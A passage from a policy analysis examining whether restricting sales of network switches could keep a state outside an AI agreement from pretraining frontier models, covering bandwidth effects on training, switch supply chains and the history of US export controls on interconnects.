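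A mixture-of-experts model does most of its computation for each token in a few experts, but all of the experts have to be in memory somewhere. DeepSeek-V3 has 685 billion parameters, counting an extra prediction module, and uses 37 billion for each token. It therefore does little arithmetic for the amount of memory it needs, so less of the data transfer can overlap with computation.

The transfers are also far more frequent. DeepSeek-V3 has 58 expert layers, and each needs one exchange to send tokens out and another to bring results back. Each micro-batch therefore requires 116 exchanges on the forward pass and another 116 on the backward pass. Nvidia's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) says a single 200-megabyte exchange takes several milliseconds over a 400 Gb/s link.

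Before any optimisation, these exchanges take about 20% of training time when DeepSeek-V3's experts are spread over 64 GPUs in one NVL72 rack, and 40% to 60% when they are spread over 64 H100s in different servers. With Nvidia's best software, sending tokens to the experts takes 0.66 milliseconds within one eight-GPU H100 server and 4.6 milliseconds across eight servers. In the NVL72 rack, it takes 0.39 milliseconds across eight GPUs and 0.68 milliseconds across 64. *Piper* (2026) also found that bandwidth drops as soon as an exchange leaves a single server.

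Software can hide much of this. Better sending routines reduce the share on H100s to 30–40%. Nvidia then overlaps one micro-batch's exchanges with another's calculations, which leaves less than 5% exposed. DeepSeek did much the same when it trained V3 on H800 chips with slowed links. However, the routines occupy part of each GPU and make its main calculations about 20% less efficient.

Overlap works here because the exchanges take roughly half as long as everything else. At a quarter of the bandwidth, they would take about twice as long as everything else, and the GPUs would be idle half the time even with perfect overlap. A haven could recover some of the lost time by sending less data between servers. For example, *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025) describes a routing scheme that removes duplicate transfers and raises throughput by about 15%. The haven could also train a model without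 experts, but that would take more computation to reach the same quality.

### Slowdowns at lower bandwidth and higher latency

In the most direct test, Kim, Satchanov and colleagues (2026), in *TRANSIT*, reduced the speed of the network cards on a cluster of H100s from 400 to 100 Gb/s. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained 1.5 times as fast at 400 Gb/s as at 100 Gb/s on 24 GPUs, and 2.4 times as fast on 16 GPUs with the work divided differently.

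Those slowdowns are much larger than in the Llama 3 405B example, probably because the GPUs communicated more often. Kim and colleagues used fully sharded data parallelism, in which each GPU stores only a slice of its copy of the model and repeatedly fetches the rest from other GPUs. This saves memory but adds network traffic, some of which Meta's version avoided.

Kim and colleagues also tried to get around the problem by moving whatever didn't fit in the GPUs' memory, such as the running averages of past corrections, into the servers' ordinary memory. This let eight GPUs train a model that otherwise needed 16, with less communication. At 100 Gb/s, each GPU ran 44% faster than in the 16-GPU setup, although the eight together were still slower than the 16. In another test, slowing the network card of one server out of 16 halved the speed of the whole run, so a haven that mixed old and new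 equipment would probably get the performance of the old equipment.

*Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers* (Bonato, Rastegari et al., 2026) uses recordings of real training runs to calculate how long each would take on other networks. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 128 GPUs took about twice as long at 100 Gb/s as at 200 Gb/s, and bandwidth above 800 Gb/s helped little. The paper also reports a slowdown of nearly 30 times at 20 Gb/s. That can't be relative to the 200 Gb/s baseline it gives for this model, because in the paper's calculations a tenfold cut in bandwidth can make a run at most ten times longer.

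Bonato and colleagues' other training run is an exception to the rule about experts. Grok-1, a mixture-of-experts model with 314 billion parameters, ran on 4,096 GPUs and hardly slowed with less bandwidth. They attribute this to calculation taking up most of the time. Grok-1 has eight large experts, while DeepSeek-V3 has 256 small ones, so Grok-1 does more calculation per transfer. Sensitivity to bandwidth seems to depend on having many small experts spread over many servers, a design common in recent models.

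Latency matters much less than bandwidth inside a data centre. In the same calculations, delays of 1 to 50 microseconds had a negligible effect on both training runs. The four-tier network of old switches in the previous section adds about 3 microseconds. Grok-1 slowed only at much longer delays, taking about 31 seconds per step instead of 11 when each message took a millisecond. When one message in ten took 250 microseconds instead of 5, training slowed by only 5%.

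These calculations leave out congestion, and including it would make slow networks look worse. They also hold the software's communication plan fixed, though a real developer would change it to suit the network. The calculations could therefore err in either direction.

*Scalable Synthesis of distributed LLM workloads through Symbolic Tensor Graphs* (2025) simulates LLM workloads as the model and the cluster grow together. Running time stayed almost flat on a very fast network but rose quickly on a slow one. The simulation is close to a worst case because it enlarges the cluster by spreading tensor parallelism over more GPUs, which developers avoid doing across servers.

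### Where data movement limits training

*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024), a theoretical study for the research group Epoch AI, estimates how large a three-month training run can get before moving data seriously reduces efficiency. It sets the threshold at 80% of the utilisation that a single GPU can sustain. For H100s in eight-GPU servers connected by ordinary InfiniBand, the limit is about 2 × 10^28 operations for a dense model and 7 × 10^28 for a mixture-of-experts model. If NVLink connected the entire cluster, the limits would be 4 × 10^29 and 7 × 10^29. The largest known training run that Epoch AI lists, xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations.

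The limit falls quickly on slower networks, because in the simplified formula that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph derive, it rises with the fourth power of network bandwidth. Cutting the connection from 400 to 100 Gb/s would lower it by a factor of 256, to about 8 × 10^25. The formula also assumes 4 million tokens per step, and the limit rises with the square of that number, so using Llama 3's 16 million would raise it to about 10^27. With 100 Gb/s connections, utilisation would therefore start to fall at around the size of the largest known runs.

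All of these estimates are very rough. When Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that batches can grow as fast as a DeepSeek paper suggests, the limit for H100s rises from 2 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^33.

A run can continue past the limit, when bandwidth is short. Adding accelerators still increases total speed, but utilisation falls roughly as the inverse cube root or fourth root of their number. To go ten times faster, a haven would need about 20 to 30 times as many accelerators. This makes extra speed very expensive, and for a small state with a fixed stockpile it could effectively cap training speed.

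In this analysis, only latency sets an absolute limit on the size of a training run, because the run's layers and steps must be computed in sequence. The study estimates this limit at about 2 × 10^31 operations over three months. The limit is inversely proportional to the square of the delay per calculation, which the study assumes is 9 microseconds, so adding 3 microseconds would cut it by nearly half. The reduced limit would still be over 10,000 times the size of Grok 4's training run.

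The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans training above 10^24 operations. Even the lowest of these estimates for a 100 Gb/s network is about 80 times that, so limited bandwidth would do little to stop a haven from breaking the ban, though it would make it harder for the haven to match the largest developers.

Some training methods avoid most of the network traffic by training copies of a model separately and combining them only occasionally. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) simulates training a 70-billion-parameter model on 16 eight-GPU servers and finds that the servers would spend over 95% of their time computing even with 1 Gb/s connections. *Agora* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained over the internet on volunteers' machines. The contributors with the longest network delays completed about 40% less work than those with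 the shortest, partly because they had weaker GPUs. Nobody has shown that such methods match ordinary training at the scale of the largest models, but if they do, the premise that training needs high bandwidth fails.

### Reinforcement learning and inference

Everything so far concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a huge collection of text. Developers then usually apply reinforcement learning. The model generates answers to many problems, a program or another model grades them, and training makes the better answers more likely.

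Generating the answers takes most of the time in each reinforcement learning step. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) collects measurements of roughly 70%, 85% and, for long answers, over 90%. Each copy of the model generates answers to its own problems and doesn't need to exchange data with the other copies while doing so. According to *OrchestrRL* (2026), leading systems use separate clusters for generating and training, and let the generators run with slightly outdated parameters so that neither cluster has to wait for the other.

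The two clusters exchange finished answers, which are small, and updated parameters, which are large. Whether the parameters take too long to send depends on the size of the model and the speed of the links. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that sending 27 gigabytes of parameters would take about a second over a link of 30 gigabytes per second, compared with 11 seconds to generate the answers. The updates for a model with a trillion parameters take up two terabytes, and sending them over a link of 10 gigabits per second would take nearly half an hour.

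But most parameters barely change from one update to the next. By sending only the changes, *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) makes the updates up to about 100 times smaller without altering the result, which would cut the half hour to 16 seconds. *AuroraRL* (2026) uses a similar idea to spread reinforcement learning over as many as four regions in North America, Europe and Asia-Pacific, with links of 1 to 10 Gb/s. It comes within 9% of the speed of a single data centre with a fast network. Its models had only 4 to 14 billion parameters, so it is uncertain whether this works as well for frontier models. The part of the system that does the training still needs a fast network, though a smaller one.

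Inference, meaning the use of a finished model, resembles the generating phase. Each copy of the model has to fit in the memory of a group of accelerators with fast links to one another. If the model has experts, tokens travel between the accelerators at every expert layer, as in training; *One-Sided Expert-Parallel All-to-All for Mixture-of-Experts Inference over NVLink* (2026) describes this traffic within the scale-up network. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 would need two eight-GPU H100 servers. A thousand such pairs could answer questions without exchanging data with one another.

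Bonato and colleagues found that bandwidth made little difference to inference, but they tested only an 8-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs. The stronger reason to expect the same of large models is that copies of a model run independently, so a state outside the agreement can add more copies without a faster network between them.

### How much of a developer's compute needs a large, fast network

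The closest available figures for a developer in 2026 are from 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its computing power in 2025 about evenly between inference and R&D. Anthropic spent most of its compute budget that year on research and training, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs made up about 10% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024. They made up 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two Chinese developers. The companies spent the rest on experiments, on generating training data, and on models they never released.

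If half of a developer's compute goes to research and 10% to 23% of that goes to final runs, the final runs use about 5% to 12% of the total. Part of that compute goes to reinforcement learning, which can use loosely connected machines. Some experiments also need a big network, but most are presumably much smaller than the run they prepare for. A limit on networking would therefore directly affect perhaps a tenth of a large developer's accelerator use.

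That tenth matters more than its size suggests, because the rest of the work requires a pretrained model. But the haven could download a model whose developer has published the parameters, improve it with reinforcement learning and run as many copies as its accelerators allow, all with modest links between groups of servers. It would need the large, fast network only to pretrain a model bigger than any it could get from others.

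## Who makes the switches, and who could refuse to sell them

To pretrain a model bigger than any it could download, a haven would have to buy hundreds or thousands of switches. The third premise is that everyone who could sell them would refuse at about the same time. This is more plausible for some kinds of switch than others, because NVLink, InfiniBand and Ethernet switches come from different sets of companies.

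### NVLink switches come with the accelerators

Nvidia fully controls NVLink, but members of an agreement could hardly withhold it without also withholding the accelerators. In the usual eight-GPU H100 server, four NVLink switch chips sit on the same circuit board as the accelerators, and Nvidia sells the board as a unit. In its annual report of February 2026, Nvidia describes its newer data-centre products as a single design that spans chips, networking, systems and software.

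The NVL72 rack's switches are easier to separate from its accelerators, because the rack has 18 trays of accelerators and nine separate trays of NVLink switches. Members could in theory sell only the accelerator trays, but members strict enough to withhold the switches would surely withhold the accelerators too. Separate control would matter mainly for a haven that already had the racks, because it would need spare switch trays as the old ones failed.

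A milder rule would let outsiders buy eight-GPU servers but not 72-GPU racks. This would limit the size of the haven's scale-up networks and would most hinder the training of mixture-of-experts models, because their experts would have to exchange data across servers. In practice, though, this would be an ordinary control on accelerators, with NVLink network size as one criterion.

Nvidia can separately refuse to license NVLink to other chip designers. It began offering licences in 2025 under the name NVLink Fusion, and Amazon plans to use the technology in its Trainium4 accelerator. A small haven is unlikely to be designing its own accelerators, so refusing it a licence would achieve little.

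Most of Nvidia's networking revenue comes from products other than Ethernet switches. Nvidia reported $14.8 billion in networking revenue for the quarter that ended in April 2026, three times as much as a year earlier. *NVIDIA Becomes #1 in Datacenter Ethernet Switching* (2026), by the market research firm IDC, puts Nvidia's Ethernet switch revenue at $2.1 billion for roughly the same quarter. The rest includes InfiniBand, network cards, cables and NVLink. The Energy Mag credits much of the previous year's growth to NVLink for the Blackwell generation of accelerators. If accelerator sales to a haven ended, a good part of Nvidia's networking sales there would therefore end too, without a separate rule.

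Other companies are building scale-up networks without NVLink. Dell'Oro Group (2026), another market research firm, expects Ethernet to win this market in the long run. *Arista steps up its Ethernet challenge to Nvidia's AI scale-up networking fabric* (Cooney, 2026) reports that the switch maker Arista released designs for such networks in October, with AMD, Broadcom, Meta and Microsoft among its partners. Nvidia's accelerators can't use Ethernet in place of their NVLink connections, but a haven that owned other companies' accelerators could connect them with Ethernet, so withholding NVLink would not limit it.

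### InfiniBand has one supplier, but buyers can leave

InfiniBand is an open standard, so any company may build switches for it, but hardly any do. Nvidia got its InfiniBand business by buying the Israeli company Mellanox in 2020 for about $7 billion. Intel had bought the other main line of InfiniBand products in 2012 and replaced it with its own technology, Omni-Path, which Cornelis Networks, a small Pennsylvania company, now sells. With so few suppliers, The Next Platform's description of InfiniBand as "proprietary" is nearly accurate in practice, even though the standard is open.

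Refusing to sell InfiniBand switches therefore takes one company and one government, that of the United States. But a chokepoint works only if buyers have no alternative, and many of the largest have already moved to Ethernet. IEEE ComSoc (2026) puts InfiniBand's share at about 80% in 2023. It describes this as a share of all data-centre switches, but the figure is plausible only for AI clusters, since ordinary data centres have long run on Ethernet. By the first quarter of 2026, Ethernet accounted for about two-thirds of spending on switches in AI clusters, according to Dell'Oro Group's *Ethernet Extends Lead in AI Scale-Out Networks Despite Strong InfiniBand Rebound* (2026).

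Buyers are moving to Ethernet partly because InfiniBand depends on one supplier. Dell'Oro Group says that Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and xAI are adopting Ethernet, and that shortages and growing clusters have made buyers want more than one vendor. A state outside the agreement that expected to be refused switches would have even more reason to avoid InfiniBand from the start.

InfiniBand sales more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. Dell'Oro Group believes that a significant portion came from upgrades to existing clusters rather than new ones. A refusal to sell would probably do the most harm to a haven that had already built with InfiniBand, because it could not extend or repair its network with another company's switches. It would have to buy Ethernet switches and rebuild.

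### Who sells Ethernet switches, and who makes the chips inside

Ethernet market shares depend on whether one counts finished switches or the chips inside them. IDC and Dell'Oro both count finished switches by revenue, but IDC covers data centres of every kind, while the Dell'Oro figures here cover only the networks that connect accelerators. Lightwave's *Ethernet broadens its lead in AI back-end networks* reports the most recent ranking of sellers, from Dell'Oro's results for the second quarter of 2026.

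| What is counted, by revenue | Period | Result | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All data-centre Ethernet switches ($10.0 billion) | First quarter of 2026 | Nvidia 21.5%, Arista 20.7%, Cisco about 18% | IDC |
| All switches in AI clusters | First quarter of 2026 | Ethernet about two-thirds | Dell’Oro Group |
| Ethernet switches in AI clusters | Full year 2025 | Celestica and Nvidia together 50% | Dell’Oro Group |
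| Ethernet switches in AI clusters | Second quarter of 2026 | Celestica first, then Nvidia, Arista and Cisco | Lightwave |

IDC gives Cisco's share of all Ethernet switches, including those in offices. The 18% follows from IDC's statement that 39.5% of Cisco's $4.5 billion in revenue comes from data centres.

Celestica, a Canadian manufacturer that builds switches for large cloud companies, leads Dell'Oro's ranking but does not appear in IDC's summary. IDC no longer reports sales by such manufacturers in its public posts, according to Morgan (2026), who estimates them in *As Goes AI Compute, So Goes Ethernet Networking*. insideHPC's *AI Back-End Networks Continue Shift to Ethernet* (2025) lists Accton, a Taiwanese company in the same business, with Arista and Cisco, behind Celestica and Nvidia.

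The shares can change quickly. Nvidia's nearly doubled in six months, from the 11.6% of the data-centre market that Butler and Jirovsky (2025) of IDC reported for the third quarter of 2025. Revenue also may not show how many ports each company ships, since Morgan suspects that higher component prices explain a fairly large part of the market's growth.

Good figures for chips are harder to find. Broadcom has about 80% of the market for high-speed Ethernet switching and routing chips, according to Rallies' *Broadcom Debuts Quantum-Safe Gen8 128G Fibre Channel Platforms*, which cites JPMorgan Chase. The same page understates the capacity of Broadcom's Tomahawk 6 by a factor of eight, so it deserves limited trust. *The Machine Behind AI*, a self-published online book, puts Broadcom's share of cloud data centres at 70% to 90%, depending on the segment.

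If these estimates cover every switch, they are hard to reconcile with IDC's figures. Nvidia uses its own chips in its switches, which leaves at most 78.5% of the data-centre market for other chipmakers. Cisco also designs chips for many of its switches. If it used them in all its data-centre switches, Broadcom's share could be at most about 61%, measured by revenue from switches that contain Broadcom chips. The higher estimates probably describe the market for chips that one company sells to another, or an earlier year.

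The supply of switches is less varied than the range of brands suggests. Celestica and Arista, two of the four largest sellers, build most of their AI switches around Broadcom chips. The four main designers of high-radix Ethernet chips, Broadcom, Nvidia, Marvell and Cisco, are all headquartered in California.

High-radix Ethernet chips may therefore be a better chokepoint than InfiniBand. They have more suppliers, but the US government has authority over all the main ones. A haven that lost access to these chips would have to settle for older Ethernet, a direct-connect network or Chinese switches.

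### From design to delivery

Much of the design work happens in Israel. Nvidia still develops networking products there, at the former Mellanox. Cisco's Silicon One switch chips grew out of Leaba, an Israeli start-up that Cisco bought in 2016. Broadcom's Jericho chips, which link accelerators within data centres and data centres to one another, originated at Dune Networks, another Israeli company. Broadcom bought Dune in 2009 for $178 million, according to The Next Platform's *Broadcom Stretches Switching Across Datacenters With Jericho 4*.

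Israel could delay future chips or withdraw engineering support, but it could not stop a shipment quickly, because the chips travel from factories in Asia to customers without passing through Israel. If Israel stayed outside an agreement, it could not simply supply Nvidia's switches to other states outside it, because Nvidia owns the designs and orders the chips.

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes almost all high-end switch chips. In fiscal 2025 it made about 95% of Broadcom's wafers, the silicon discs from which chips are cut, according to Medici List's summary of Broadcom's annual report. That figure covers all of Broadcom's products, but TSMC also makes the company's main switch chips. The Next Platform reports that TSMC makes Tomahawk 5 on a 5-nanometre process and Tomahawk 6 on a 3-nanometre one. Jericho 4 also uses the 3-nanometre process. TSMC makes the current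 high-end switch chips for Nvidia, Cisco and Marvell too.

TSMC has less leverage over older designs. Broadcom's first 12.8 Tb/s chip, which has an eighth of Tomahawk 6's capacity, used a 16-nanometre process, and Samsung, Intel and GlobalFoundries can all make chips of roughly that kind. But moving a design to another manufacturer takes a lot of new engineering, so switching would be a slow way around a Taiwanese refusal, and someone would still have to supply the design.

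After fabrication, other companies package and test the chips. Those Broadcom uses include ASE, SPIL and Foxconn from Taiwan and Amkor from the United States. Broadcom then keeps most of its stock in a warehouse in Malaysia. Customers take legal ownership of most products in the Malaysian state of Penang, according to edgar.tools' *Segment Information*, which reproduces data from Broadcom's filings. They then move the goods to their destination.

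This gives Malaysia more direct control over Broadcom's chips than most discussions of AI policy suggest. It also limits what Broadcom can know about where its chips end up. The company's sales figures by country rely mainly on the delivery location that buyers specify, and many of those buyers are distributors or manufacturers who will resell the chips inside other products.

Many electronics manufacturers could build a switch once they had the chip. Broadcom's *Form 10-K* for fiscal 2025 lists cloud companies, AI developers, equipment makers and system integrators among the customers for its AI products. Blocking sales of assembled switches would require many firms in many countries to cooperate, while withholding the chip would stop all of them.

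Software offers even less control. The Next Platform notes that the largest cloud companies wrote their own Linux-based operating systems for switches, and Microsoft released one of these, SONiC, as open-source software that anyone can download. Morgan also mentions DriveNets, which sells a router operating system for commodity hardware. Switches still need drivers from the chipmaker, which could withhold updates and technical support. That would make the network harder to run, but the switches would keep working.

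| Step | Main companies | Governments with the most direct hold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip design | Broadcom, Nvidia, Marvell, Cisco | United States; Israel, for some of the engineering |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan |
| Packaging and testing | TSMC, ASE, SPIL, Foxconn, Amkor | Taiwan, United States |
| Storage and delivery of Broadcom chips | Broadcom | Malaysia |
| Assembly into switches | Celestica, Nvidia, Arista, Cisco, Accton | Canada, United States, Taiwan |
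| Operating software | Cloud companies, open-source projects | None with much effect |

Israel, Taiwan and Malaysia are outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, the main international group that coordinates controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. If members of an AI agreement added switches to the group's list, they could not expect every relevant government to follow, although Israel bases its own controls on that list. Taiwan and Malaysia have recently shown that they can impose export controls themselves. In June 2025, Taiwan began to require permits for exports to Huawei and the Chinese chip manufacturer SMIC. A month later, Malaysia began to require permits for exports of American AI chips.

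### Suppliers outside American ownership

China has the largest group of switch makers outside American control, led by Huawei. Elsewhere the choice is small.

Xsight Labs, an Israeli start-up with some American investors, sells a 12.8 Tb/s Ethernet switch chip called X2. It has the same capacity as the old switches in the earlier example, so a haven would need about 14,336 X2s to connect 131,072 accelerators. Xsight also plans two faster chips, X3 and X4. In mid-2025, The Next Platform expected them to catch up with Tomahawk 6 after Marvell's chips but before Huawei's. TSMC makes Xsight's chips, so either Israel or Taiwan could stop the supply.

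The French company Eviden, part of the Atos group, developed a network called BXI for its supercomputers. The second version's switches have 48 ports at 100 Gb/s. By the formula for Clos networks, they can connect 1,152 accelerators in two tiers and 27,648 in three. That speed would be a serious handicap mainly for mixture-of-experts models. BXI also needs its own network cards, so a haven would have to buy the switches and cards from the same supplier. In 2025 Atos agreed to sell the business that makes BXI to the French state, which would then have the final say over every BXI sale.

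Japan's Fujitsu built a direct-connect network for Fugaku, a supercomputer with more than 150,000 processors. The network hardware is part of Fujitsu's own processors, so it can't connect a stockpile of Nvidia servers. Nokia, in Finland, sells data-centre switches to anyone, but builds many of them around Broadcom chips.

These companies show that the knowledge to make switches exists outside the United States and China. None of them could quickly supply a haven with the newest class of switch. But if Israel or France allowed the sales, a haven could use switches from Xsight or Eviden to exceed the cap on cluster size at a higher cost. An agreement would therefore need to include Israel and France as well as the United States and Taiwan, even though neither Israel nor France has a large share of the market.

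### What a joint refusal would require

The companies could not safely organise a refusal themselves. Competitors who agree not to supply a customer may break competition law, including in the United States, and a company that refused alone would lose the order to a competitor. Governments would have to order the refusal, preferably with something like the "no undercut" rule that Trager and colleagues propose.

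How many governments must cooperate depends on what they want to stop. The United States alone might be able to cut off new chips of the Tomahawk 6 class, since it can give orders to all four main designers. Taiwan could also stop nearly all fabrication of these chips without American help. Keeping existing chips in finished switches from reaching states outside the agreement would also require the cooperation of Canada, Malaysia and other countries where manufacturers hold stock. Cutting off slower alternatives too would require Israel, France and China.

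All this assumes that the haven is not one of these countries. If Taiwan were outside the agreement, members would find it much harder to deny it TSMC's chips than to deny them to a state that imports everything.

The suppliers would lose little by refusing to sell to a small haven. At the $694 per port that Wang and colleagues assumed, the switches for a two-tier network of 131,072 accelerators would cost about $270 million, or $1.1 billion if each accelerator had an 800 Gb/s connection. Even the larger order is about 1% of the $107.6 billion that Nvidia earned from data centres in its latest quarter. That order is about 11% of one quarter's worldwide sales of data-centre Ethernet switches, but the haven would place it only once.

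For now, a company that refused to sell to a haven might lose almost nothing. Lightwave reports that Dell'Oro expects supply to hold the market back for at least another year or two, so the company could sell the same switches to another buyer. A refusal will cost more when the shortage ends. A haven could also offer several times the normal price, which would tempt a small supplier more than Nvidia or Broadcom.

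The calculation would be very different if China stayed outside the agreement and members treated it as a haven. Deliveries to China and Hong Kong brought Broadcom about $11.2 billion in fiscal 2025, roughly 17% of its revenue, according to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises company filings. That figure includes all products, not only switches. Customers with headquarters outside the United States provided 31% of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2026, down from 48% two years earlier, according to the company's *Segment Information*.

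Whether one defector could undo the refusal depends on its place in the supply chain. A designer could supply everything a state outside the agreement needed, but none of the four main designers could do so openly without the US government's consent. An agreement that didn't include the United States would be unlikely to succeed anyway. Taiwan could legally make Broadcom's chips only for Broadcom. A manufacturer such as Celestica or Accton could sell only the chips it already had, and Broadcom could then stop supplying it.

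One manufacturer's stock could still be enough, because the haven needs so few switches. The Taiwanese technology publication DIGITIMES reported in *全球AI後端乙太網路交換器3Q26銷售額倍增 1.6T出貨破百萬埠* (2026) that more than a million 1.6 Tb/s Ethernet ports shipped in the third quarter of 2026. Each 102.4 Tb/s chip provides 64 of these ports, so a million ports take about 16,000 chips. The 131,072-accelerator cluster needs 768 such chips (5% of that quarter's supply) at 200 Gb/s per accelerator, or 3,072 (20%) at 800 Gb/s. The haven could already have all the switches for its cluster by the time Broadcom stopped supplying a manufacturer that broke the rules.

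## Earlier attempts to control the links between processors

No government has yet refused to sell switches to keep another country's clusters small. The United States has come closest. It limited the speed of exported computers in the 1990s, and in 2022 it limited how fast exported AI chips could exchange data. It has also long had a licensing rule for equipment that links computers. Most of these controls targeted China and Russia rather than small states.

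### How clusters undid the computer limits of the 1990s

In the 1990s, US export rules rated a computer by its calculated speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). An Intel 386, the processor in many desktop computers around 1990, scored about 6. From 1996, computers sold to about fifty countries, including China, Russia and India, required a licence above 7,000 MTOPS if the buyer was civilian and above 2,000 if the buyer was military.

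These limits drew on *Building on the Basics* (1995), a study for the US government in which Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart examined which computers a government could control. They judged this by how many units makers had sold, how big and expensive each one was, whether resellers handled it, and how much its owner relied on the maker for support. They concluded that machines of up to 4,000 or 5,000 MTOPS were already beyond control, and that this threshold would rise to about 7,000 by 1997. Above the threshold, a few makers sold large machines directly to customers they knew, so controls could still work.

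Switches meet the same criteria rather poorly. Two people can carry one, resellers stock them, and more than a million ports of the newest speed shipped in one quarter of 2026. The chips inside switches meet the criteria better because so few companies design them.

The limits also applied to only one machine at a time. The formula added up the processors that a maker had built into one computer, counting a processor that didn't share memory with the others at 75% of its speed at most, and less if its links were slow. But it ignored computers joined by an ordinary local network, so a buyer could import any number of small computers without a licence and join them afterwards. In 1994, Thomas Sterling and Donald Becker at NASA connected 16 ordinary processors by Ethernet into a cluster called Beowulf, and others soon copied the design.

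The government responded mostly by raising the limits. *Category 4*, a copy of part of the US control list from 2001, requires licences above 6,500 MTOPS. Within a few years the limit had risen to 190,000 MTOPS.

In 2006 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs these controls, replaced the formula as well. The new measure, adjusted peak performance, counts only arithmetic on 64-bit numbers, in trillions of operations per second. It multiplies the speed of vector processors, used in specialised supercomputers, by 0.9 and the speed of all others by 0.3. A vector machine reached the new limit of 0.75 at 0.83 trillion operations per second, and a cluster of ordinary processors reached it at 2.5 trillion.

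BIS (2006) gave two reasons for the change. The old formula rated cheap clusters as highly as special-order supercomputers, although the supercomputers mattered more for national security. China also already had clusters built from ordinary parts on the Top500 list of the world's fastest computers, so a lower limit would have withheld nothing. One, the Dawning 4000A in Shanghai, ranked tenth in the world in June 2004. Its 2,560 AMD processors could perform about 11 trillion operations per second, or 3.4 on the new scale, more than four times the new limit.

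Officials had also considered measuring the links. According to BIS, proposals since 1999 had included a formula that used memory or interconnect bandwidth, and another that simply counted processors. BIS rejected them all because they raised problems of definition or required even more confidential data from manufacturers.

This history, often taken to show that controls on computing are futile, is weaker evidence against withholding switches. Builders could get around the limits with clusters because the parts, including the network, were sold without restriction. The Dawning 4000A used Myrinet, a fast network from the Californian company Myricom. The US government could have tried to withhold Myrinet, though the builders might then have used Ethernet, as Sterling and Becker had.

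### The licence entry for equipment that links computers

At the time, the control list had an entry for linking equipment, 4A003.g, which is still in force. The 2001 version covered equipment specially designed to connect computers externally at more than 1.25 gigabytes per second. Myrinet carried about 0.25 gigabytes per second in each direction, well below the threshold.

As of August 2026, the entry in BIS's *The Commerce Control List* covers equipment "specially designed" to combine the performance of computers through external connections that carry more than 2.0 gigabytes per second (16 gigabits per second) per link in one direction. A port on the old 12.8 Tb/s switches from the worked example carries 200 gigabits per second, and a port on Nvidia's newest InfiniBand switch carries 800. If speed were the only test, the entry would cover almost every switch in a modern data centre.

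Other parts of the text greatly narrow the control. A note excludes internal connections such as backplanes, passive equipment such as plain cables, and "network access controllers", which include ordinary network cards. The words "specially designed" also exclude Ethernet switches that also serve offices, banks and web companies, because they were not designed to combine the performance of computers.

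Much of the remaining equipment falls under a separate rule, by which computer equipment that performs telecommunications or local-network functions is assessed under Category 5, which covers telecommunications, rather than by the standards for computers. The rule appears in the instructions for licence applications on CustomsMobile, an unofficial copy of the regulations. The 2001 list had a similar note, with an exception for control units that directly connect the internal channels of processors. InfiniBand has some features of both local networks and these direct connections, which is one reason it is hard to classify.

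Even equipment that falls under 4A003.g can go to most countries without a licence application. The entry is subject to a moderate level of national-security control, but it qualifies for an exception called GBS, which excludes China, Russia and some other countries. In 2001 a second exception, for civilian users, also covered many sales to China. BIS abolished it in 2020, so the terms for China are now stricter than when the Dawning 4000A was built.

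The threshold has risen by only 60% since 2001, while the fastest common Ethernet port has gone from about 1 to 800 gigabits per second. An entry defined by what equipment was designed for stops working once ordinary equipment can do the same job, however low the entry's speed limit. To cover Ethernet switches, members of an agreement would have to define them by something measurable, such as the total capacity of the switch chip, and accept that the definition would also cover switches for ordinary data centres.

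### The 600 GB/s limit

In October 2022, the United States began controlling AI chips themselves. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* required licences to send certain advanced chips, and computers containing them, to China. The main control covered a chip only if it could both calculate above a set speed and exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with chips other than memory, counting both directions.

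The second test rested on the same idea as the second premise, that a chip with slow links is of little use in a large cluster. It was also the easier test to avoid. Nvidia's A100 exchanged exactly 600 GB/s over NVLink, so Nvidia made a version for China, the A800, that exchanged 400 GB/s. It then made the H800, a version of the H100 with NVLink speed cut from 900 GB/s to 400 GB/s. Both did AI calculations as fast as the originals.

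The test would not have covered switches in any case. A 51.2 Tb/s switch chip moves 6,400 gigabytes per second in each direction, more than ten times the limit, but it does too little arithmetic to meet the other test.

In the earlier Llama 3 example, the H800's slower links would slow training by only roughly 11%, even without any changes to the software. The tensor traffic that takes about half a second per step over an H100's NVLink would take 1.2 seconds over an H800's, so a step of 6.2 seconds would become one of about 6.9.

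A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the link test with one based on a chip's computing speed. It also added a test of computing speed per unit of chip area, so that makers could not escape the control by selling many small chips in place of a large one. The new control covered both the A800 and the H800.

Unlike the H800, Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had the full 900 GB/s of NVLink but only about 15% of the H100's calculating speed. That makes it poor for training but quite good for inference, which depends more on moving data. In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip with the same memory or interconnect bandwidth. The controls now covered link speed again, but this time a chip could need a licence for its bandwidth even if it wasn't fast at arithmetic.

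### How DeepSeek worked with slower links

The best-documented use of the H800 is the training of DeepSeek-V3. According to DeepSeek's technical report, the company trained the model on 2,048 H800s, with eight in each server and 400 Gb/s InfiniBand between the servers. The full training took 2.79 million GPU-hours, or just under two months.

DeepSeek adapted both the model and the software to the hardware:

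- It avoided tensor parallelism during training, which spared NVLink its heaviest load.
- It let the router send each token to experts on at most four servers. A token crossed InfiniBand once to reach a server, and NVLink then passed it on to the right GPUs inside.
- It overlapped the exchanges with calculation. Otherwise the GPUs would have spent about as long on exchanges between servers as on calculation.
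- It reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each GPU for communication, which gave up about 15% of them.

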